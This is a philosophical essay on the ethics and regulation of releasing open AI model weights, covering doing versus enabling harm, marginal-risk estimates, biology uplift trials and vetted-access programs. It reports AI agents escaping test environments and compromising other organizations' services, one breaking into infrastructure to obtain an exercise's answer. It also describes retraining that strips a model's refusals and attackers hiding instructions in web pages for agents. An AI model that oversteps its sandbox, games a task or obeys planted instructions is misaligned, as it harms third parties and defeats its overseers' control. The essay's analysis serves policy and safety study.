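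It also makes Barry and Øverland's second test difficult to apply. In simple cases, they explain a complete causal process by the transfer or release of energy, and the electricity that runs a downloaded model comes from the misuser's computer. Woollard objects that this account is too narrow, since a payment through internet banking can also be part of an unbroken sequence. Software is more like the bank payment than the cart, so it shouldn't matter much that the developer supplied no electricity.

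Releasing a model is further removed from causing any one harm because people use models in so many ways. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts AI tools for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses, with an ordinary exploit, a program written to break into one particular target. The paper suggests that building the AI tool is more like teaching students how to test systems. A teacher is further removed from a particular break-in than the person who wrote the code for it.

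The author of an exploit can warn the owner of the vulnerable system and withhold the exploit until there is a fix. According to Happe and colleagues, this is hardly possible for a general tool that isn't aimed at any known flaw. The tool's generality weakens its connection with each attack, but it also removes one of the usual precautions.

The developer also doesn't know who will download the weights, only that some of them will probably be criminals. Barry's arms exporter, by contrast, knows which regime is buying and what it does to its people. The developer's ignorance makes release less like a cause of any particular attack but more like a cause of the overall amount of crime, because the total no longer depends on one person's decision. Happe and colleagues add that AI tools have sharply lowered the skill an attacker needs, so the users include people who skipped the long training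 in which professionals learn ethics along with technique.

A person who strips out a released model's refusals makes an extra deliberate choice, which puts more distance between the developer and the harm. But releasing the weights also takes away the filters that protect a hosted model. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that someone who withdraws a barrier merely allows harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs his continued effort or isn't yet in operation. A developer might claim that the filters fit this description exactly, but they protect people from the developer's own product. Like a zookeeper who unlocks a tiger's cage, a developer who removes them does more than stop providing protection.

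Many people may handle the weights before anyone gets hurt. One company might retrain the model, another might host it, and a third might build it into a product. Each of these decisions makes the original developer's link to the harm less direct, especially if someone else later adds the dangerous ability.

Happe and colleagues illustrate this with a toolmaker who gives a hacking program the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. Later, a user leaves the program unchanged but swaps in a newer AI model, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They think this weakens the case for blaming the toolmaker, even if the program still contributed to the harm. But it does little to weaken the case for blaming the newer model's developer, who added the ability to get around the safeguards, regardless of how many people are in the chain.

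Together, these features make releasing weights a case of enabling harm by supplying a means. The main reason to think it causes harm instead is that a model can do some of the work by itself, and that share keeps growing as models improve.

### When the model does more of the work

Suppose a misuser gets instructions from a downloaded model for breaking into a hospital's network, then types the commands himself. He chooses the hospital, the night and every step, and he can stop when he sees that he has reached an intensive care ward's computers. The model works like an interactive guide to locks. All of the harm results from his free and informed choice, so the developer has the same defense as the locksmith.

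Now suppose he tells an AI agent to break into the hospital's network and demand a ransom, and then goes to bed. An agent is software that uses a model to pursue a goal by running programs and taking other actions. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model carried out entirely by itself, and that somebody used another openly available tool to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

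The sleeping misuser chose the crime and the victim but not the route, and he wasn't awake to stop the agent when it reached intensive care. If he realized that patients might die and didn't care, their deaths still fall within his choice, because Hart and Honoré's formula covers someone who recklessly risks a harm. But suppose the agent gets in through a supplier's computers and disables a second hospital on the way. If he had no reason to expect this, the developer can't point to his choice as the free decision that led to that damage.

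Perhaps all the responsibility passes to the misuser, because the agent was acting for him. Kamm thinks this can happen between people. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a traveler, Jim, will shoot one. Kamm thinks that if Jim accepts, the captain alone is responsible for that death. But if Jim had secretly learned that the captain would release the others and had shot one on his own initiative, she thinks Jim would bear some responsibility.

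McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, finds it hard to believe that the captain could decide where the blame will lie simply by choosing whether to make the offer. He thinks people who act on behalf of others are more responsible than Kamm supposes. If a model can't be blamed, there is no blame to pass from it to the misuser. Even if Kamm is right, her argument doesn't clear the developer, because the developer is less like Jim than like someone who trained Jim and sent him to work for whoever asked.

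In the last case, a small company downloads the same model and runs it as an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network. The agent leaves that network, breaks into a stranger's server and damages the records there. Nobody chose this harm, so no misuser's choice comes between the release and the harm. The company chose to run the agent and perhaps should have restricted it better, but such carelessness is not a decision to harm anyone.

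Something close to this has happened. According to Happe and colleagues, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments while the companies were evaluating their hacking abilities, and compromised other organizations' services. OpenAI's agent was supposed to solve a hacking exercise but broke into its infrastructure to get the answer. These incidents show that an agent can do this sort of damage without anybody asking for it, though they aren't evidence about released weights because the companies were testing their own agents.

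A developer whose released model behaves like this is like a carmaker whose brakes fail. The runaway agent resembles the gale in Bazargan-Forward's bulldozer examples rather than the vandal, because nobody has exploited the developer's mistake. It's reasonable to say the developer helped cause the damage. The remaining questions are whether it could have known and what it should have done.

Even if the company is innocent, someone else may have chosen the harm. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, so that an agent doing a harmless task reads them and attacks another site. In that case, the attacker made the intervening choice.

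Philosophers have only begun to apply the distinction between doing and allowing to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's view that a machine, like a person, can violate a victim's moral status, so prohibitions based on that status may apply to both. It also reports Woollard's view that how the distinction applies to a machine's designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish. That seems right for the company and the developer, since we would blame the company more if everyone expected companies to confine their agents, and the developer more if everyone expected agents to stay where they were put.

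### Who should answer for the harm?

The traditional toolmaker's defense is that tools have no purposes of their own, so only the people who use them should answer for the results. Buytaert (2026) gives a sympathetic example in *Responsibility follows control*. He founded Drupal, a free program for building websites that anyone can copy and change. He writes that if someone runs a fraudulent site with Drupal, the project isn't responsible merely because that person used its code.

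Happe and colleagues accept part of this defense. By analogy with the law on people who act through agents, they suggest that a user who delegates a task to an autonomous system stays responsible for its foreseeable actions, unless someone designed the model for malicious purposes or hid a backdoor in it. But the user's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's. Happe and colleagues also exclude malicious hackers from their recommendations, because such people don't follow the profession's ethics.

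The toolmaker's defense is strongest when a misuser only asks the model questions and carries out the harm himself, and weaker when his agent disables a hospital he never meant to touch. If a small company's agent causes harm by accident, all the responsibility would, under this defense, fall on a user who intended no harm and may have known much less about the model than its developer did.

Buytaert thinks responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant decision, and that several people, not only users, may share it. For example, when someone privately reports a flaw in Drupal, the project's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. The project should answer for that timing because it controls it, but not for the fraudulent site.

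For open weights, he would hold developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and the sites that distribute models responsible for checking files and showing where they came from. Companies that build products would be responsible for the data and tools an agent can reach and for deciding which actions need a person's approval. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this with drunk-driving laws. The drunk driver is responsible, but in many American states a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

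This handles the runaway agent well because it identifies particular decisions. The company decided to let the agent reach the internet, and the developer decided how thoroughly to test whether it would stay within its instructions. But developers give up control by releasing the weights, so the release itself might seem to free them of responsibility.

Buytaert accepts that once a developer releases a model that makes catastrophic harm much easier, nobody may have meaningful control over it again. His argument therefore implies that the developer should answer for the decision to give up control. But this complicates the principle, because if the developer is responsible for everything that foreseeably follows from that decision, it is also responsible for much of what distributors, companies and users do later.

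The philosopher Luciano Floridi would spread responsibility even more widely. According to Happe and colleagues, he starts from the fact that many morally neutral acts can add up to a serious wrong. By default, he holds everyone who was causally relevant to the outcome fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, though reasons can override this default. Each contributor would then have to give a reason for being excused, whereas Buytaert expects us to identify a decision that the contributor controlled.

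This has the advantage that the developer, the host and the company that built the product can't excuse themselves merely by saying that the others were involved, just as the two hunters who fired at the same moment couldn't. Barry extends the point to larger groups. He thinks that if ten people put waste into a river and poison someone downstream, each should answer for it, even if five loads would have been enough.

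But causal relevance alone includes far too many people, such as somebody who posted a chemistry lesson that ended up in a model's training data. Happe and colleagues object that their toolmaker could neither foresee nor prevent the newer model's behavior, and we normally blame people only for what they could foresee and prevent. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a related problem. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible, because almost everything we do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk of harm beforehand.

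A similar limit would make Floridi's view more plausible. We could presume that people are responsible only if they increased the risk and could have known it. That would excuse the author of the chemistry lesson, and usually the toolmaker, but not a developer whose own tests revealed the danger. It would also bring Floridi close to Buytaert, who expects developers to answer for testing and release.

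### Does the label settle anything?

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide a beginner through making nerve gas. The developer could serve nearly all of the model's honest users by hosting it, but releases the weights anyway, and a stranger uses them to kill people on a train. Because the developer foresaw a grave danger and had a good alternative, our opinion of the release would hardly depend on whether it caused the deaths or only enabled them.

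According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought doing harm was harder to justify than allowing it, but he also held that blame for violating someone's rights depends much more on motive and expected harm. Justice Everywhere's *A Symposium on The Ethics of Indirect Intervention* describes Helen Frowe's argument that a government can act wrongly by helping even a justified rebellion, if the help enables the deaths of innocent people and the government could have prevented more harm in another way. The blog post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in the right way to the people who get hurt.

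McMahan adds that who will bear the responsibility isn't itself a reason for Jim to shoot or not to shoot. Jim should think about the captives. A developer deciding whether to release a model should likewise think about who might die and who might benefit, not whether people will blame somebody else afterward.

Whether release counts as doing harm or enabling it matters more when the reasons for and against release are closely balanced. Suppose a model carries a small risk of serious misuse. If the developer hosted it instead of releasing the weights, the developer would lose some market share, and rural clinics that can't send their records elsewhere couldn't use the model. Barry and colleagues suggest that enabling harm is about as hard to justify as allowing it when the agent wants to spare other people a loss, but harder to justify than allowing it when she wants to spare herself. If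 they are right, the developer can appeal to the clinics' needs, but its own loss of market share is a weak justification. If release counted as doing harm, even the clinics' needs would be a much weaker justification.

Causation may also matter independently of fault. Tadros, in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, imagines two women who each write to a hit man, telling him to kill Dan. One letter arrives and the other gets lost in the mail. The women are equally wicked, but only one has put Dan in danger. Tadros argues that fault and causation each affect how much harm we may do to a person to remove a threat.

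He also argues that an innocent bystander has an enforceable duty to save Dan if she can do so with little burden to herself, so under some conditions Dan may force her to help. If that's right, the state could ask a developer to accept a small burden, such as waiting a week while hospitals repair a flaw, even if releasing the weights would only allow harm. The state would need further justification to impose a large burden, and whether the developer contributed to the danger would then matter.

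Whether enabling harm counts as doing harm matters most under the narrow version of the harm principle, which permits the state to restrict only people who themselves do harm. If it doesn't count, the state could restrict a careless developer whose agent might accidentally damage a stranger's server, but not one that knew its model would help somebody gas a train. It would be very odd to protect the worse developer because a murderer's choice came between its decision and the deaths. Anyone who wants to keep the narrow version therefore has good reason to count knowingly enabling harm as doing harm, at least in some cases.

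## How much harm does a release add, and does that settle the matter?

If ten websites already explain how to open a lock, an eleventh guide will help very few burglars. Defenders of open release often argue similarly that people who would misuse a new AI model already have textbooks, search engines and older models, so we should judge its release only by the harm it adds, called its marginal risk. Anyone who accepts the broad version of the harm principle has to estimate marginal risk, because restricting a release can't prevent harm that would have happened anyway.

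### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought the idea into the debate over open weights. They ask anyone who warns of a misuse to work through six steps. The first three are to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe how much of the harm already happens, and describe the existing defenses. The last three are to give evidence that open models make things worse, consider how easily people could build new defenses, and state any assumptions. Of seven earlier studies they checked against these steps, six were incomplete.

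They also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for programs that search software for flaws, since attackers already had such programs and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024, before AI agents could carry out whole cyberattacks, so it needs redoing.

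Estimates of how much harm a release adds depend heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline limited to the technology of 2023 from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they mean. The same model can add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with an open model released last month. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights or host it also needs to compare the harm from releasing the weights with the harm people would do through the hosted version.

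### Testing a model the way an attacker would

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain a finished one. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less able. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to compete in hacking contests.

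The altered model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. On four outside biology tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above R1, DeepSeek's open model. It did worse than o3 on every hacking test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk.

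OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models the way it retrained gpt-oss, so it probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the decision to release: whether attackers could bring the model up to the company's threshold for high capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second is about marginal risk. A model that attackers could bring up to the threshold might still add little risk if other open models were already above it.

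A developer may also be able to reduce the harm a release adds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data stripped of text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the others on everything else. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

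But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore hinders novices who don't know what to look for more than it hinders experts who already have the relevant papers. Filtering may also need to be thorough, since OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

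### Do models help novices?

Test scores show what a model knows, but a misuser has to apply that knowledge. Several recent trials have compared people with and without access to an AI model.

The largest gains have come in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 novices, some of whom spent up to 13 hours on one task. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, and the study randomized only some of its assignments. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards, so a developer shouldn't assume that hosting a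 model prevents all misuse.

A laboratory trial, by contrast, found no clear benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. The tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of five separate tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

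Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a larger trial on planning, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 people with minimal training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if it improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the grading scale. The model's help met this standard only for radiological plans.

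Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are guesses about what would have worked. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its content filters, and the system passed a repeat test. That result is reassuring for a hosted model but not for one released with open weights.

The newest trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two open models. Twenty people without a science education spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection AI's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish that,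 because nobody in it worked without a model.

The one high scorer also deserves more attention than an average gives, because an attack needs only one person to succeed. That person may not be a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they ask better questions and can check the answers.

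### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, ten people each try to carry out an attack that would kill 1,000 people. With the tools they already have, each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so the expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 10 a year. A developer then releases a model that raises each attacker's chance to 1 percent. Expected deaths rise to 100 a year, so the release adds 90.

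If nobody else would ever have released such a model, the release adds those 90 deaths every year until defenses improve. If an equally capable open model would have appeared six months later anyway, the release adds only 45 deaths in total. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Added deaths per year | Added deaths if a substitute arrives after six months |
|---|---|---|
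| None | 90 | 45 |
| 100 attackers instead of 10 | 900 | 450 |
| Chance of success was already 0.5% | 50 | 25 |
| Release raises the chance only to 0.2% | 10 | 5 |
| A success kills 10 people | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A success kills 1 million people | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Release also attracts 10 more attackers | 190 | 95 |

The delay before a substitute arrives matters as much as the other inputs. The total falls to 7.5 deaths if the delay is one month and rises to 450 if it is five years.

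An expected 90 deaths a year here means that the chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 1 percent a year to almost 10 percent. In most years nobody dies, and in a bad year at least 1,000 people do. A developer could therefore release the model, see nothing happen for five years, and wrongly conclude that it had been safe.

A trial could also easily miss the danger. If 77 people each have a 1 percent chance of success, there is nearly an even chance that none succeeds. So a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could find no successes in either group even if AI had made success ten times as likely.

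### A million small risks

Suppose people download the model a million times in a year, and the would-be attackers account for ten of those downloads. The release adds 0.09 successful attacks a year, or about one for every 11 million downloads. Nobody would stop a stranger from downloading a file because of a risk that small.

But the developer makes a single decision that permits every download, and the 90 expected deaths result from that decision. Dividing them by a million makes each download's share look negligible but doesn't reduce the total. The average is also misleading, because ten people account for all of the risk, while a nurse who uses the model to translate a leaflet adds none. If the developer could identify those ten, it could refuse them and give everyone else the file.

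This is why the state can have a reason to restrict the release even though an honest user's own copy endangers nobody. But the state must add up the benefits of a million downloads as well as the risks.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* makes a similar calculation about real models. It estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly in making biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths come from the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. It suggests that the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

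These figures are not quite consistent. An extra 0.1 percent chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about a third of a percent, or deadlier pandemics. The post does say that some possible death tolls are extremely large and that the estimate is very uncertain.

Compared with the invented example, the added chance of a disaster is about 27 times smaller, but the disaster is 30,000 times worse. The estimate also assumes that hosted models have strong safeguards against this use, that there are enough terrorists with at least slight competence, and that companies selling synthetic DNA still screen orders poorly. The post suggests that better screening could remove most of the danger at this level of capability. One commenter doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, since terrorists pass up easier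 ways of doing so.

The figure of 100,000 deaths is also the difference between having such models openly available and having none, so it doesn't measure the marginal risk of the second or tenth model to reach that level. The trials so far don't settle whether any open model has reached it.

### What would a restriction cost?

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the risk. They describe several benefits besides letting people adapt models and study their workings. People can decide for themselves how an open model should behave. Smaller companies can build products without depending on a rival, although the expensive chips still come from a few suppliers. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, which they can't do if a company has withdrawn the model.

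Defenders also benefit from open models. A hospital can use one to search its own network for weaknesses without sending the results to another company. Open models are also often cheaper to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $85 with comparable hosted models. Attackers also pay less, so the lower cost helps the public only if defenders make better use of it.

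We have to count benefits the same way as harms, by how much the release adds. If a clinic could get nearly the same service from last year's open model, the new release adds little for the clinic.

The forum post attempts to compare the harms and benefits in money. It values each death at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, and argues that the ordinary benefits of open release probably wouldn't cover the cost of 100,000 deaths. At the same prices, the deaths in the invented example cost $90 million to $900 million a year, or $90 to $900 for each of the million downloads. The release would be worth that only if the average user gained at least as much from the weights as from the best alternative. People may reasonably object to pricing deaths at all, especially when those who benefit aren't the ones who die, but a legislature still has to decide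 even if it refuses to compare the harms and benefits.

The post concludes that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths. It puts the chance that AI systems will take over from humanity at roughly 30 percent, and argues that open weights reduce this danger by helping outside safety researchers and raising public awareness of what AI can do. Even so, its author declines to campaign for release, because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could provide much of the benefit by releasing only small models, which are probably less dangerous.

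### "If I don't publish it, someone else will"

Sometimes this argument succeeds completely. If an equally useful model is already free to download, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of whatever is better about it. But the existing model has to be a real substitute, including in how readily it helps misusers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. A developer whose model is no more capable than GLM-5.2 can fairly say that misusers don't need it.

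More often, the substitute doesn't exist yet, and a release adds harm only until one appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, suggests how long that might take. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best hosted models. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

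So if the developer of a leading hosted model released its weights today, it might make those abilities available to everyone four to seven months early. At 90 deaths a year, that would mean between 30 and about 53 deaths. AISI tested only cyber capabilities, and it cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that hosted models made in April 2026. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers later placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest hosted models.

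The delay could save more lives than this sum implies. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and if hospitals repair their systems during those months, attackers will also do less damage afterward. If nobody uses the time, the sum doesn't change. Lawfare describes a warning from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) based on the belief that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't make an early release harmless.

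The argument also lowers the estimate of a release's benefits. If a rival would have published an equivalent model in six months, patients and researchers gain only six months' use from this one. The added harm and the added benefit shrink together, so a release that would do more harm than good over a year will usually do so over six months.

### When every publisher has the same excuse

Suppose three developers finish equally capable models in the same week. Each reasons that its own release adds no harm because the other two will publish anyway. All three publish, and expected deaths rise by 90 a year. Each calculation was correct given what the others were going to do, just as neither of the two hunters who fired together changed whether the victim died.

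A government with authority over all three developers could still have prevented all 90 deaths, because it could have restricted all of them. If a government had authority over only one, restricting its release would have prevented no deaths and deprived the country's own citizens of a useful product. That government therefore has reason to seek an agreement with other countries before imposing a restriction alone.

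The developers' reasoning also requires certainty that somebody else will publish, which they rarely have. If there is an 80 percent chance that somebody else will publish at once, and otherwise nobody will, then one developer's release adds 20 percent of the 90 deaths a year, or 18 expected deaths. Developers have an interest in overestimating that chance, and announcing that release is inevitable may encourage rivals to go ahead. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so dividing the total risk equally among them still gives each at least a tenth of it. With three developers, each share of the 90 deaths would be 30.

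Publishers can have the same excuse when they release models one after another. Suppose each of nine models raises the attackers' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point over the last. Each adds 10 expected deaths a year, which a developer might call immaterial, but together they add 90. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk. The research organization GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls it a "boiling frog" effect, and adds that standards can collapse suddenly if one company's lapse leads many others to lower theirs.

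Reflection AI's assessment of Beam illustrates the problem. The company gives a model its lowest risk rating if it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 models. But several others were within a point of Beam, and all 13 scored at least 48 percent. The reference score for human experts was 31 percent. Compared with the other models, Beam added almost nothing, and the next developer can include Beam in its baseline. That developer may not test at all. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models within weeks of a similar release without presenting comparable evaluations.

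A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would count the earlier increases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognizes that moving baselines allow "risk creep", but points out that a fixed one could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue. A fixed baseline can also mislead a legislature about what a restriction would achieve. By the time the ninth model is ready, the first eight have already added 80 expected deaths a year, so banning the ninth would prevent only another 10.

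## If restriction can be justified, which restrictions does the principle allow?

A legislature that has estimated how much harm a release would add must still choose a response, and a ban on publication is the most drastic one. Feinberg's formula supports a criminal law only when no other means would be equally effective while doing less damage to other values. Taken literally, that condition would almost never rule out a ban, because a ban usually prevents at least slightly more harm than anything milder. A better test is whether preventing that extra harm justifies the extra loss of liberty. If checking users' identities would stop nine attacks in ten, the case for a ban depends on whether stopping the tenth is worth restricting liberty further.

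### From a warning to a ban

The table lists six restrictions, roughly in order of how much liberty they take.

| Restriction | Harm it could prevent | Lawful use it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Accidents and careless use by honest people | None |
| Testing before release | Harm from dangers the developer hadn't noticed | Use during the tests, and use of models whose developers can't afford them |
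| Delay while defenders prepare | Attacks on weaknesses that defenders can repair in time | All use until the delay ends |
| Access for vetted users | Misuse by people who would fail the checks or fear leaving a record | Use by honest people who can't qualify or who want privacy |
| Withholding one component or result | Misuse that depends on the missing part | Research and defense that need the same part |
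| Ban on publication | All misuse, unless misusers can get an equivalent elsewhere | All public use |

The table's order is only rough. It ranks a delay as milder than an omission, but a locksmith would rather leave one diagram out of his guide than wait ten years to post it.

Requiring a warning barely restricts anyone. A developer might have to tell hospitals that its model sometimes exceeds limits on what it may access, and a careful hospital would then keep the model away from patient records. But the warning wouldn't stop someone who wants to misuse the model, and too much detail might even help them identify which model to download.

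Testing prevents harm only if somebody acts on the results. Five large American developers have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that these tests at first had no consequences, though the government could still use what it learned to stop a release.

A delay is worth imposing only if defenders can use the time. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A two-month delay could therefore be right for a report on a software flaw but nearly useless for a method of making a virus spread.

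Withholding one component allows the rest to be published. A laboratory can announce that an animal virus could become more contagious and omit the method. A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Few honest readers will need what is withheld, but those few may include vaccine researchers.

### A poison register for AI models

Mill's register recorded who bought a poison and why, and otherwise left honest customers free to buy it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with a modern version of the register for one of them. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

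For cybersecurity, Anthropic asks applicants for much the same information as Mill's poison seller asks of buyers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organization must give its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe the work they want to do. Anthropic also requires most approved users to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

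The program has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access covers writing exploits or breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organizations can apply, and they need evidence such as a professional accreditation or certified staff. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

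Defense Access is close to what Mill had in mind, because it takes an honest person a little time and leaves a name on record. Red Team Access is more like the doctor's certificate he rejected, because an independent researcher with an excellent reason to write an exploit can't get it. Mill's objection counts against using the stricter procedure for work that the simpler one would make safe enough. The objection isn't decisive, since someone with a powerful hacking tool could do far more damage than someone with arsenic.

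Anthropic also has more power than Mill's shopkeeper, who recorded a name but never saw what the buyer did with the purchase. Anthropic can look for signs of misuse and withdraw access when it finds activity that breaks its rules. Its program can therefore stop misuse in progress, which a register can't, but it intrudes more on honest users' privacy.

Restrictions also burden people who stay with Fable. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed risky-looking requests to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic put the rate at fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and admitted that some of the requests would be harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms but kept virology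 and toxicology off limits. Presumably, many of the original blocks had not protected anyone.

When Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, it still expected to block some innocent requests. It judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Given that danger, an occasional refusal seems a small burden on a student. A toxicologist who can't use the model in her own field has a stronger complaint, and the obvious way to address it is to give vetted users access.

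### Why a download can't have a register

Anthropic can run these programs only because it keeps the weights. If it published Fable's weights, it would in effect publish Mythos as well, since users could strip out the safeguards. A website could require identification before each download, but this would identify only the first recipient, who could pass the file to anybody.

If the state can't register a model's users, it loses an option between unrestricted release and a ban. Whether it should then ban the release depends on how much danger the model adds. A model that adds no serious danger doesn't need a register, just as shops don't need a list of buyers to sell kitchen knives.

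If a model could help a beginner start an epidemic, the lack of a register of users counts against releasing it, since the publisher could have kept one by hosting the model. The worst case is a model that is dangerous to release but whose most valuable users, such as hospitals that can't send their records elsewhere, can't use a hosted version. The state then has to choose between losing those uses and accepting the danger, because no safeguard like Mill's register can keep the uses and limit the danger.

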